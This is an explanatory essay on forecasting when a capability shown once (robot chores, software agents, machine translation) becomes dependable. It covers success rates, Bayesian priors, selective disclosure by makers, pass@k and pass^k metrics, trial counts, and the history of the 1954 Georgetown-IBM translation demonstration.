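# Forecasting from capability demonstrations: estimating when something done once will be done dependably

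## What lies between a first success and a dependable capability

Forecasting from capability demonstrations means using a public demonstration that a machine can do something to estimate when people will be able to rely on it to do it. A company releases a video or a result, and someone else has to decide whether to plan for the capability to arrive soon, much later or not at all.

In *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, a video and announcement from the robot maker Figure, two humanoid robots tidy a bedroom in under two minutes. They open doors, hang up clothes, put rubbish in a pedal bin and make the bed together, each using its own camera images to infer what the other is about to do. McQuarrie (2026) described the video on 26 May 2026 in *Figure's Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy Showed Two Humanoids Making a Bed*. Figure gave neither the number of attempts nor a success rate, so the video shows only that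 the robots managed the routine once. A hotel manager needs to know when robots like these will be able to tidy rooms they have never entered, without supervision, and reliably enough to be worth having.

On 17 September 2026 Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and posted four hours of video of a robot working in them. This time the successes were counted. The robot, running a newer model called Helix 2.5, succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to a report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Scoring was strict. A robot tidying a living room had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, partial work earned nothing, and a single safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new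 to the model, but Figure had trained it on the three chores (tidying, bed-making and towel-folding) elsewhere.

### Terms

A *demonstration* shows publicly that a system has completed a task at least once, however many attempts it took. The bedroom video is one. The 420 trials measure a *success rate*, the probability that a system completes a given task on one attempt under stated conditions.

Success rates depend a good deal on the conditions. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5, in homes new to it, matched the rate the older Helix-02 had reached at a single site where Figure had already collected training data. Helix-02, the model in the bedroom video, therefore probably succeeded about half the time at chores of this kind in a familiar setting, though its rate on the two-robot routine may have been higher or lower.

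A success rate also depends on what counts as one task. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* shows a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes, a job of 61 separate actions. If each action succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, and one slip ruined the job, the whole job would succeed about 54% of the time (0.99 to the power 61). Raising that to 90% would require a success rate of about 99.8% on each action. This calculation overstates the difficulty, because robots can recover from some slips, but it explains why a buyer can learn little about how reliably a robot does the dishes from its success rate at picking up a plate.

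A capability is *dependable* when the system meets a stated success rate, on a stated range of tasks, without human help. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot capabilities from the research group Epoch AI, describe a machine from DYNA Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. That is dependable for napkins, at a standard of 99%, over one day. Robots from Physical Intelligence, also in the survey, were less reliable with family laundry, succeeding on 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) reports that no robot can yet reliably handle the whole laundry process from basket to ironing.

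Paid use does not show that a robot is dependable. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, October 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids for a home-cleaning service. A company can sell such a service while its staff watch over the robots or take control when they get stuck. Loki Robotics told Rivière and Denain that its cleaning robots had worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but that many unusual situations had required a person to control them remotely. An estimate of dependability therefore needs to include how often people take control.

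The *delay* is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and the date it becomes dependable. If robots first tidied a bedroom in May 2026 and met a hotel's standard in May 2032, the delay would be six years.

Forecasters should give a delay as an *interval estimate*, a range with a stated probability of containing the true value. For example, if Figure's 420 trials were independent, an 80% interval for the success rate in homes like these would run from about 53% to 60%. The interval should be somewhat wider because there were on average 14 trials per home, and trials in the same home shared a layout. A date can be forecast in the same form, such as "between 2028 and 2037, with 80% probability".

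*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who issues a hundred 80% intervals is well calibrated if about eighty of them contain the true value. The idea also applies to a machine's confidence in its own work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant whose bug warnings, issued with 90% confidence, are right only 55% of the time. A team that automatically blocked software changes based on these warnings would hold up dozens of sound ones.

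A *reference class* is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their outcomes to guide the forecast. For the bedroom robots, it might be earlier household machines or warehouse robots, and the forecast depends on which is chosen. Robots that pick varied items already work in warehouses. But a company can design a warehouse around its robots, as Rivière and Denain point out, while a home keeps changing. A forecaster who used only warehouse cases would probably expect home robots too soon.

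### The four unknowns

Four quantities determine the delay: the success rate today, how fast it rises, the rate the use requires, and the time needed for testing, cost reduction and permission. It helps to write them down together. Call a tenfold cut in the failure rate a *nine*, as from 90% success to 99%. Let s be today's success rate, r the required rate, T the years it takes to gain one nine, and L the years for testing, cost and permission. Counting from the day on which s holds, the wait is roughly

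wait = T × log₁₀[(1 − s) / (1 − r)] + L

The logarithm is the number of nines still missing. When s is the rate on the day of the first demonstration, the wait is the whole delay between first success and dependability. The formula assumes that each nine takes as long as the one before, which may well be too optimistic, since rare failures give engineers few examples to learn from. It also adds L at the end, although some testing can run while the system is still improving.

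A video barely constrains the success rate s, because a single success is compatible with a wide range of rates, and the range is even wider when a company chooses which attempts to show. A few hundred trials, with successes and failures both counted, narrow the range to a few percentage points.

The speed of improvement is harder to estimate. Figure's robot model succeeded 56% of the time after pretraining on recordings of human activity, while a comparison model with the same architecture and chore data but without that pretraining succeeded 9% of the time, as 腾讯科技 makes clear. The difference measures the effect of the pretraining, not progress over time. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore*, nevertheless described success jumping from 9% to 56% one month into a data-gathering programme, and asked whether 95% might follow in a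 few more months. Going from 56% to 95% would mean cutting failures from 44 in a hundred to 5, nearly a full nine of reliability, and the time this would take cannot be estimated from the trials alone. Koetsier also reports a relation that Figure fitted between the amount of data and performance, but using it to predict a date would require a forecast of how fast useful data will accumulate and some reason to expect the relation to hold at much higher success rates.

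There is also a dispute about when to extrapolate. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that past trends are often the more reliable guide for tasks that AI already performs at some minimal level. For tasks AI cannot yet perform, Erdil prefers to reason from the task's difficulty, using evidence such as the computing power the human brain uses or the supply of training data. Erdil argues that people who extrapolated from the AI of 2016 missed most of what mattered by 2025. A real demonstration brings a task closer to being one for which trends are useful, but establishing a trend takes at least two comparable measurements at different dates. Erdil also warns that benchmark scores do not rise in a straight line.

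The required success rate depends on the use. Rivière and Denain put it above 90% for a general household robot that folds laundry and cleans, and above 99% for warehouse picking. A system at 56% is about 0.6 of a nine short of the household standard and about 1.6 nines short of the warehouse standard. Where failures can kill, engineers set far stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Because this target covers only catastrophic errors and is measured per hour, it does not convert neatly into a success rate per attempt.

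Testing, cost reduction and permission then take time. A higher required success rate takes more testing. A robot with a true success rate of 99.9% would probably complete 420 trials without a failure, and so would one at 99.99%, so 420 trials are too few to tell them apart. Testers need ten thousand attempts to expect ten failures from a system that fails once in a thousand. Cost can delay the adoption of a machine that already works. Rivière and Denain list Figure's humanoid at $130,000 and estimate that a large consumer market would open at around $20,000. A regulator, an insurer or an employer may also have to give permission. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum thresholds before they move an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself) from a pilot into full service, much as aviation systems must first be certified.

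### One system, two uses

How reliable a system must be depends on its use, so "when will it work?" has no single answer, even for one system. Suppose an AI model can both draft letters and steer a car, and that 80% of its letters need no correction and 80% of its drives end without a serious error.

A 90% success rate may be enough for drafting letters, because the person who asked for the draft reads it before sending it, and a bad one wastes only a few minutes. Rabanser and colleagues note more generally that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

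At 90%, a car that drives itself twice a day would make a serious error about every five days. Suppose people would accept one serious error in fifty years of such driving. This figure is illustrative, not a regulator's standard, and many people would want better. Fifty years of two drives a day is 36,500 drives, so the required success rate is about 99.997%, roughly three and a half more nines than the letters need. The table applies the formula to both uses, leaving out the time for testing, cost and permission.

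| Use | Required success rate | Nines missing from 80% | Wait at 1 year per nine | At 2 years per nine | At 4 years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters that a person checks | 90% | 0.3 | 0.3 years | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |
| Driving with nobody at the wheel | 99.997% | 3.9 | 3.9 years | 7.7 years | 15.5 years |

The same uncertainty about the pace adds less than a year of uncertainty to the letter-writer's date and more than a decade to the car company's. A high required rate makes the date both later and less certain. Anyone who can redesign the work so that a person or a program catches the errors lowers the required rate, and may bring the date forward by years without improving the system.

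### Why an interval, and why "never" belongs in it

Two forecasters can both answer "2032" with very different confidence. One may think 2031 to 2033 nearly certain, while the other would not be surprised by 2028 or 2050. A hotel chain deciding whether to sign a ten-year cleaning contract would act differently on the two forecasts, but could not tell them apart from the date alone. A single date also makes the forecaster hard to judge afterwards, whereas an interval with a probability attached can be scored. These intervals are usually lopsided, because the early end cannot fall before today and the late end has no natural limit.

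Some demonstrated capabilities may never become dependable enough for their intended use. Progress can level off below the required success rate, the price can stay too high, or a regulator can refuse to approve the use. People may also quite often choose something simpler instead. Rivière and Denain, for example, expect purpose-built machinery to outperform a robot trained for one narrow industrial task.

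Ignoring the possibility that a capability never becomes dependable also distorts the forecast dates. Let q be the probability of never, and G(t) the probability that the capability is dependable by date t, given that it eventually becomes dependable. The overall probability by date t is then (1 − q) × G(t). Suppose q is 15% and G(2032) is 50%. The overall probability by 2032 is 42.5%, so the median is later than 2032. The usual 80% interval, which leaves 10% of the probability at each end, has no upper date because the overall probability never exceeds 85%. A forecaster can instead give a 10% chance of before 2028, 75% of 2028 to 2045, and 15% of later or never. Nobody can observe "never", so grouping it with "later" lets people check the forecast in 2045.

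### What the six cases supply

A forecaster can't determine all four unknowns from a new demonstration alone and has to draw on older ones. Machine translation, first shown to the public in 1954, has the longest record, which can show how the date depends on the kind of translation a reader needs. Driverless cars illustrate how much work it takes to raise reliability from, say, 99% to 99.9%, and the need for permission to operate. Machine-learning weather forecasting helps show how short the testing stage can be when there are already daily scores and a working service to compare a new method against. In mathematics, a system with a low success rate may still be useful because a computer can check finished proofs and discard the failures.

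The last two cases concern software agents. Tests on tasks of known length give success rates at successive dates, which provide a direct estimate of how fast the agents are improving. Repeated runs of the same task, together with records from real work, show how much an average success rate can overstate the reliability of a system that people need to work every time.

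## What one success says about an unknown success rate

The formula for the wait starts from today's success rate, which a forecaster often has to estimate from a single success after a demonstration. That success is most informative when the maker named the task beforehand and made only one attempt, in public.

### One success in one known attempt

Let p be the unknown success rate. A forecaster who starts with no view about p can treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This distribution of belief, held before seeing the evidence, is called a uniform *prior*. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence at each value of p, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. The likelihood of one success is p, so the updated belief, or *posterior*, has density 2p.

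Statisticians call this distribution Beta(2,1). The uniform prior is Beta(1,1), and a Beta(a,b) prior becomes Beta(a + c, b + f) after c successes and f failures. The mean of Beta(2,1) is 2/3. The probability that p is below x is x², so the central 90% interval runs from √0.05 to √0.95, or about 0.22 to 0.97. The chance that the system succeeds more than 90% of the time is 19%, and the chance that it succeeds more than 99% of the time is 2%. In terms of the wait formula, a system within this interval is between 0.4 and 1.9 nines short of a 99% standard.

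The mean is also the probability that the next attempt succeeds. Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (translated 1902), wrote that after n successes in a row, the next attempt succeeds with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). This rule of succession becomes (c + 1)/(n + 2) for c successes in n attempts. Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day, then added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. The rule suits someone who has only the tally, so an engineer who knows why the robot managed to grip the sheet should be able to make a better forecast.

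Applying the rule repeatedly gives the chance of ten further successes in a row:

2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 11/12 = 2/12 = 1/6

The terms rise because each new success raises the estimate of p. Even so, the odds are five to one that a system with one success will fail at least once in its next ten attempts. Treating 2/3 as the known success rate would put the chance of ten straight successes at (2/3)^10, or 1.7%, which is far too low because it ignores the possibility that the system is very good.

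The error bars that AI evaluations usually report are useless after a single success. The standard formula adds and subtracts a multiple of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate. After one success in one attempt, p̂ is 1, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated 80,000 small evaluations. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals taken from Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures) did much better. The simulation drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that these intervals assume, which favors them, but the Wilson interval, which uses no prior, also did well. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports a bigger gap between methods at smaller sample sizes. With 15 yes-or-no results, the Wilson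 interval contained the true value 96% of the time, while the popular bootstrap method, which resamples the observed results, did so only 69% of the time.

### How much the prior matters

With so little data, the estimate depends mostly on the choice of prior. *Prior distributions*, a chapter of the Bayesian statistics textbook *The BUGS Book*, warns that if the exact form of a vague prior affects the conclusion, the data are too few to support a conclusion on their own.

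A forecaster who claims to know nothing about a success rate must still choose which rate to put a uniform prior on, and the choice affects the forecast. Take the 61-action dishwasher job again, with the same success rate for every action and no recovery from slips. A uniform prior on the rate for a single action gives the whole job a 1 in 62 chance of success, whereas a uniform prior on the rate for the whole job amounts to betting that each action succeeds about 99% of the time.

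Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for choosing a prior that, for a given experiment, gives the same beliefs whatever scale the forecaster uses. For a success rate, the rule gives Beta(½,½), which puts extra weight near 0 and 1. After one success, the mean is 75% and the chance of ten further successes is 34%, twice the chance under the uniform prior. Some statisticians have used Beta(0,0), which puts even more weight near 0 and 1, but after one success it puts all the probability on a success rate of 100%. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, prefer the uniform prior among those proposed as uninformative.

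Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue for using real information instead of an "uninformative" prior. They consider an event that has not yet happened in any trial, and the same reasoning applies to a system that has not yet failed. After ten trials without the event, the upper 95% limit on its rate can range from almost zero to 24%, depending on which uninformative prior the analyst picks.

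Before a system first succeeds at a task, earlier systems have usually tried it and failed, which suggests a low success rate. A Beta(1,19) prior roughly describes the belief of someone who has seen one success in twenty attempts. One more success raises its mean only from 5% to 9.5%, and ten further successes would still be extremely unlikely. But this prior responds too slowly to new evidence if the new system may be of a different kind. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the system resembles its predecessors, described by Beta(1,19), and a 20% chance that it is something new, described by the uniform prior. One success is ten times as likely under the second description, so the probability that the system is new rises from 20% to 71%, and its expected success rate becomes about 50%.

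A mixture like this is probably the best starting point for most first demonstrations. The uniform prior is a reasonable default when the forecaster has no record of similar systems and treats the whole job as one attempt. Jeffreys's prior is easier to defend for a fixed, repeatable setup, where a machine tends to work nearly always or hardly ever. Beta(1,19) on its own makes sense only when the system is a minor variation on others with a long record of failure.

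### When the maker chooses what to show

All of this assumed that a failure would have been as public as the success. Suppose instead that the maker makes n independent attempts, publishes a success if there is one, and otherwise publishes nothing. The probability that a video appears is then

1 − (1 − p)^n

With n = 100 attempts, a system that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of producing a video, and one that works 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance. The video therefore helps rule out a nearly hopeless system but provides little other information. Under a uniform prior, the posterior mean success rate is (n + 3)/(2(n + 2)), which is 2/3 for a single attempt and 50.5% for a hundred. Under the two-part prior above, the probability that the system is something new now rises from 20% to only 23%.

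Usually the viewer does not know n and needs a prior for it too. Jeffreys suggested giving an unknown count a probability proportional to 1/n, as The BUGS Book describes. If n can be anything from 1 to 100, this prior gives a 19% chance that the maker made only one attempt. Seeing the video lowers that to 12%, because makers who try more often are more likely to have a success to show. The mean for p is then 56%. If n could be as high as 10,000, the mean drops to 53%. The upper limit should depend on how many attempts the maker could practically make. A robotics company would struggle to film 10,000 bedrooms, but a software company can run a program that many times overnight.

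| Prior for p | Evidence | Mean | Central 90% interval | Chance of ten further successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | 50% | 5% to 95% | 9% |
| Uniform | One success in one known attempt | 67% | 22% to 97% | 17% |
| Uniform | At least one success in 10 attempts | 54% | 11% to 95% | 10% |
| Uniform | At least one success in 100 attempts | 50% | 6% to 95% | 9% |
| Uniform | At least one success, n unknown (1 to 100) | 56% | 10% to 96% | 11% |
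| Jeffreys | One success in one known attempt | 75% | 23% to 99.8% | 34% |
| Beta(1,19) | One success in one known attempt | 10% | 2% to 22% | under 0.0001% |

The most useful thing a maker can disclose is how many attempts it made and how many failed. One success in 100 attempts gives a mean success rate of 2%, and 70 successes give a mean of 70%, but either record could produce the same two-minute clip. A published mathematical proof may also omit the number of failed attempts that preceded it.

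Knowing the number of attempts helps a reader judge a system's success rate, even when the maker counts a task as solved after a single success. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a report on Google's Gemini models in which a challenge counts as solved after at least one success in N attempts, with N between 5 and 30 depending on the challenge's complexity. A system that succeeds on 5% of attempts would solve 23% of such challenges with 5 attempts at each and 79% with 30.

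Human help weakens the evidence in a similar way. If a hidden operator rescues half of the attempts that would otherwise fail, the likelihood of a success becomes p + (1 − p)/2, and the mean estimate of p after one success in one attempt falls from 67% to 56%. The maker should therefore say how often anyone took control.

The choice of task matters as well. A company that tries twenty chores once each and films the one that works has made twenty attempts, and the filmed chore is probably among the robot's best. Naming the task in advance removes this problem. If the company discloses nothing, a long uncut recording is the next best evidence. In 100 sessions of ten attempts each, a system that succeeds half the time has only a 9% chance of at least one perfect session, while one that succeeds 70% of the time has a 94% chance.

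### pass@k and pass^k

Makers of software agents can repeat a task cheaply, and evaluators have two standard ways to summarise the results. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. For a single task with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k

Pass@k has the same formula as the selection likelihood. A pass@100 score gives the share of tasks on which a maker with 100 attempts could expect to have at least one success to show.

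Evaluators estimate pass@k and pass^k from n recorded runs of a task, c of them successful. The estimate of pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs drawn at random from those n succeeded, which is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that putting the observed success rate into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives scores that are too low on average. The estimate of pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeeded, C(c, k)/C(n, k), and comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents in customer-service roles. With five successes in ten runs, pass@3 is about 92% and pass^3 is about 8%. Evaluators then average the estimates over tasks.

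That average depends heavily on how success rates vary between tasks. A system that succeeds half the time on every task averages 50%, and so does one that always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and solves the rest half the time. The uniform system has a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%, while the uneven system's figures are about 67% and about 33%.

The uniform system is better for work where someone can check the answers and throw away the bad ones. For unsupervised work, the uneven system is far more useful, provided its users can find out which third of the tasks it always solves. The uneven pattern is realistic, since an agent built on GPT-5 showed roughly these proportions in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on software tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours.

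Variation between tasks also affects what we can infer from one success. If the uneven system solves a task picked at random, the probability that the task is one it always solves rises from 1/3 to 2/3. The probability that it will solve the same task again is then 5/6, but the probability that it will solve a different task picked at random is still 1/2.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of consistency by averaging (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks. With many runs per task, the uniform system scores 0 and the uneven one scores 2/3.

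Actual agents fall between the two patterns. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents on a set of 500 software repairs. One agent succeeded on 34.4% of single attempts, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its success rate had been 34.4% on every task, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 0.5%. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use several tools in turn, Kimi-K3 averaged 74%, with a pass@3 of 88% and a pass^3 of 59%. With a uniform rate of 74%, these would have been 98% and 40%.

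A high pass@k is poor evidence of dependability, and on some tests it is not even good evidence of skill. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that on a benchmark that never changes, an agent could earn its pass@k score by storing one successful sequence of actions and replaying it blindly. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose replacing pass@k with Bayesian estimates and intervals. When they ranked eleven models on competition mathematics problems, their method needed about 27 runs per problem on average to settle on the ranking that 80 runs gave, while pass@k needed about 48. They also suggest using results from an older version of a model as the prior for a newer one. This gives forecasters a useful prior based on real data, though it will understate progress if the new version is much better.

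Sometimes an evaluator wants pass@k for a k much larger than the number of runs available. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that the success rate p varies across problems according to a Beta(α,β) distribution. They choose the α and β that best fit the observed counts of successes and failures, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over that distribution. They also use most of their runs on the hardest problems. They checked their predictions against 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, which involved programming, mathematics or getting models to misbehave. Their predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods, one of which often predicted success rates above 100%.

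The same fit gives pass^k if one averages p^k instead, but a forecaster interested in dependability should be wary of borrowing the whole method. Kazdan and colleagues note that telling a 25% task from a 75% task adds almost nothing to a prediction of pass@k at large k. The distinction matters much more for pass^8, which is 0.002% for the first task and 10% for the second. To predict pass^k, the runs should go to tasks that the system nearly always solves. The smooth curve can also be badly wrong at large k. A beta distribution with the same mean and spread as the uneven system above, Beta(¼,¼), gives a pass^8 of 29%, not far from the true 33%. At k = 100 it gives 15%, while the true figure is still 33% because the system never fails on a third of the tasks. The method also assumes fresh, independent attempts, so it does not cover agents that learn from their mistakes between tries.

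### How many trials dependability needs

Suppose a buyer wants evidence that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time, and the system completes n trials without a failure. If its failure rate were f, the probability of such a clean record would be (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits its formal treatment to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For f = 1%, the exact answer is 299 trials. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29 trials for a 10% failure rate and 2,995 for 0.1%, so each tenfold cut in the failure rate requires about ten times as many trials. By the same calculation,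 one known success supports only the claim that the success rate is above 5%.

A Bayesian with a uniform prior gets almost the same number. After n trials without a failure, the posterior is Beta(n + 1, 1), which puts 95% probability on a success rate above 99% once n reaches 298.

Even a system that exceeds the standard can easily fail this test. With a true success rate of 99.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. At 99.9%, the chance is 74%. A tester can instead allow one failure in 473 trials, or two in 628, and keep the same 95% confidence, but has to choose the plan before starting. Someone who runs 299 trials, sees a failure and then continues gives the system a second chance to pass, which the 95% figure does not account for.

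The trials must also be independent and resemble the work the system will do. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, warns that robot trials are often correlated because they share a setup or an operator. Suppose a robot completes ten trials without a failure in each of 30 homes. If the layout of each home fully determines whether the robot succeeds there, the 300 trials count as only 30 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 9.5%. Even 299 successes on one chore would not show that a robot can do other chores. To support a claim about a range of tasks, the tester has to sample from the whole range.

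The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. After 299 trials without a failure, the limit is 1%, but the posterior mean from a uniform prior is 0.33%. Using the limit instead of the mean in the wait formula would add almost half a nine to the remaining distance.

Winkler and colleagues give a medical example of this mistake. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the mean of an informed posterior gave 5.3%, so the supposedly cautious figure made the danger look smaller. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a related problem in drug regulation, where the rule can overestimate the frequency of a side effect that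 nobody saw in the trials.

When failures are very rare, a clean record is weak evidence of how rare they are unless it is very long. Kaur compares a system with another that fails half as often. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean record of 520 trials multiplies the odds that the system is the better one by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies the odds by only 1.3. For the same reason, driverless cars must be driven enormous distances to prove they are safe.

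Kaur suggests designing tests that good systems are much more likely to pass than bad ones. If a good system passes a test 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, a single pass multiplies the odds that the system is good by nine. A robot maker could look for such tests among the conditions in which earlier models failed, such as dark rooms or tangled sheets. These tests would help tell a good robot from a bad one, but the tester would still need trials in ordinary homes to estimate how often the robot fails there.

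## Machine translation after the 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English versions within seconds. Scientists, government officials and reporters watched, and the story made the front page of the New York Times the next day. Léon Dostert and Paul Garvin, linguists at Georgetown University, designed the experiment, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed it. Earlier researchers had only written about machine translation or simulated it with paper and punched cards, so this date is a reasonable starting point for measuring the delay before machine translation became dependable.

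### What the computer could translate

The dictionary had 250 entries, some for whole words and some for stems or endings, with at most two English equivalents each. Hutchins gives the fullest account in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. He counts 61 sentences and notes that the dictionary contained only the vocabulary needed to translate them. Most of the sentences were short statements about organic chemistry in a few fixed patterns, such as "TNT is prepared out of coal". The others were about politics, law and military affairs.

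The program used six rules to choose between equivalent translations and order the words, based on number codes that Garvin had attached to the dictionary entries. The verb *yavlyayetsya* could become "appears" or "constitutes", depending on the code of the word before it. Garvin gave "Vladimir" the code for "appears", which produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". He gave "understanding" the other code, which produced "constitutes an important factor" in a sentence about international understanding and political questions. The program would have mistranslated a sentence calling Vladimir an important factor. Hutchins concludes that a bigger dictionary would have let the program handle more chemistry sentences of the same patterns, but that Garvin had tailored the other entries to the demonstration's general sentences, which reporters preferred to quote.

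The audience heard a good deal about these limits. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), gave the numbers of words and rules and called the experiment "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. Dostert warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. He expected translation to begin with a separate dictionary for each technical field and to reach everyday language later. He forecast that in five years, perhaps three, electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact".

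Later retellings broadened the forecast. The website History of Information, for instance, says participants claimed that translation would be a solved problem within three to five years. Dostert's version was narrower but is hard to score, because he named neither the areas nor a standard of quality, and "may well" doesn't specify a probability.

### Why success did not carry over to open text

The team had fitted the dictionary and codes to the 61 sentences, so the successful translations were almost no evidence of how the system would handle other text. If the sentences had been a random sample of Russian, 61 successes would have put the failure rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. Fitting a system to its test sentences is a more severe kind of selection than hiding failed attempts, because even a complete record of attempts would not reveal it.

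Translating text beyond the chosen sentences raised three difficulties, the first of which was vocabulary. A much larger dictionary that covered 95% of the words in ordinary text would contain every word of only 36% of twenty-word sentences, if the missing words were spread at random.

Ambiguity gets worse as the dictionary grows, because each added meaning creates another choice. ALPAC (1966), a report by a committee that US government research sponsors set up to assess the field, printed four later systems' translations of an article about space biology. Two of them translated a Russian word as "onion/bow" and left the reader to choose. One translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and another translated the phrase for cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics".

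The third difficulty was that the meaning of a word can depend on something several sentences earlier, while the 1954 rules looked only at neighbouring words or word parts. Michael Zarechnak of the Georgetown group later pointed out that the chosen sentences also contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. Russian has no articles, and Garvin mostly avoided having to supply "the" and "a" by picking sentences whose translations needed few.

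The demonstration attracted money from the Central Intelligence Agency, provided through the National Science Foundation. But the enlarged Georgetown group studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it, according to *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004). The systems that followed used different methods on different text, so a forecaster could not have treated the demonstration as the first point on a curve of improvement.

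### The ALPAC report

The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) counted something as machine translation only if it produced useful text without human translation or editing. The committee found that nobody had achieved this for general scientific text and that nobody was about to. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones.

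The report also contains early evidence about reading for gist. In a 1965 study, readers of uncorrected machine translations of Russian physics papers were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations. Their comprehension was 29% lower, compared with 25% lower in the earth sciences. The committee called such output mostly decipherable, but slow and painful to read and sometimes wrong. A physicist with no other way to read a Russian paper might have accepted a translation of this quality, but few casual readers would have.

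ALPAC then compared eleven of the 1954 system's sentences with output from the 1960s, observed that the older ones read better, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins rightly objects that the comparison is invalid because the 1954 program was a showcase built for a small set of sentences. The mistake matters for forecasting because quality appeared to fall when engineers moved from hand-picked sentences to articles they had not chosen, even though the range of text a machine could attempt was growing enormously.

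The report probably lengthened the delay too. Nelson (1967) described a field with few American projects left, and Chandioux (1977) blamed the report for the closure of many research centres. Steadier funding might have brought useful systems sooner, but it is unlikely to have saved decades on open text, since the methods that eventually worked needed far more computing power and digitised text than anyone had in 1966.

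### Weather bulletins and aircraft manuals

The first clear success was METEO, a system from the TAUM group at the University of Montreal. It began translating Canadian weather forecasts from English to French every day in 1977. By the mid-1980s it was translating 8.5 million words a year, and Isabelle and Bourbeau (1985) described it in *TAUM-AVIATION* as the only system then producing high-quality translations that needed no human revision.

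Weather bulletins suited machine translation because they are repetitive. Before METEO, a translator had about half an hour to return each bulletin, and the stereotyped sentences were so boring that errors were common (Kittredge, 1981). METEO accepted only certain types of bulletin, and it rejected about 20% of its input. It printed the sentences it could not analyse on a terminal, where a human translator completed them (Thouin, 1981). METEO was therefore dependable for about 80% of its input and could identify the rest.

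TAUM began a second project in 1976, to translate aircraft maintenance manuals. Its prototype, demonstrated in 1979, covered only hydraulic systems. The project used the same languages as the first and more advanced methods, but the sentences were far more complicated. "Remove dust cap and drain plug", for example, can mean to remove two things or to remove one and drain the other. As of 1981 the system produced no translation for 20% to 40% of sentences.

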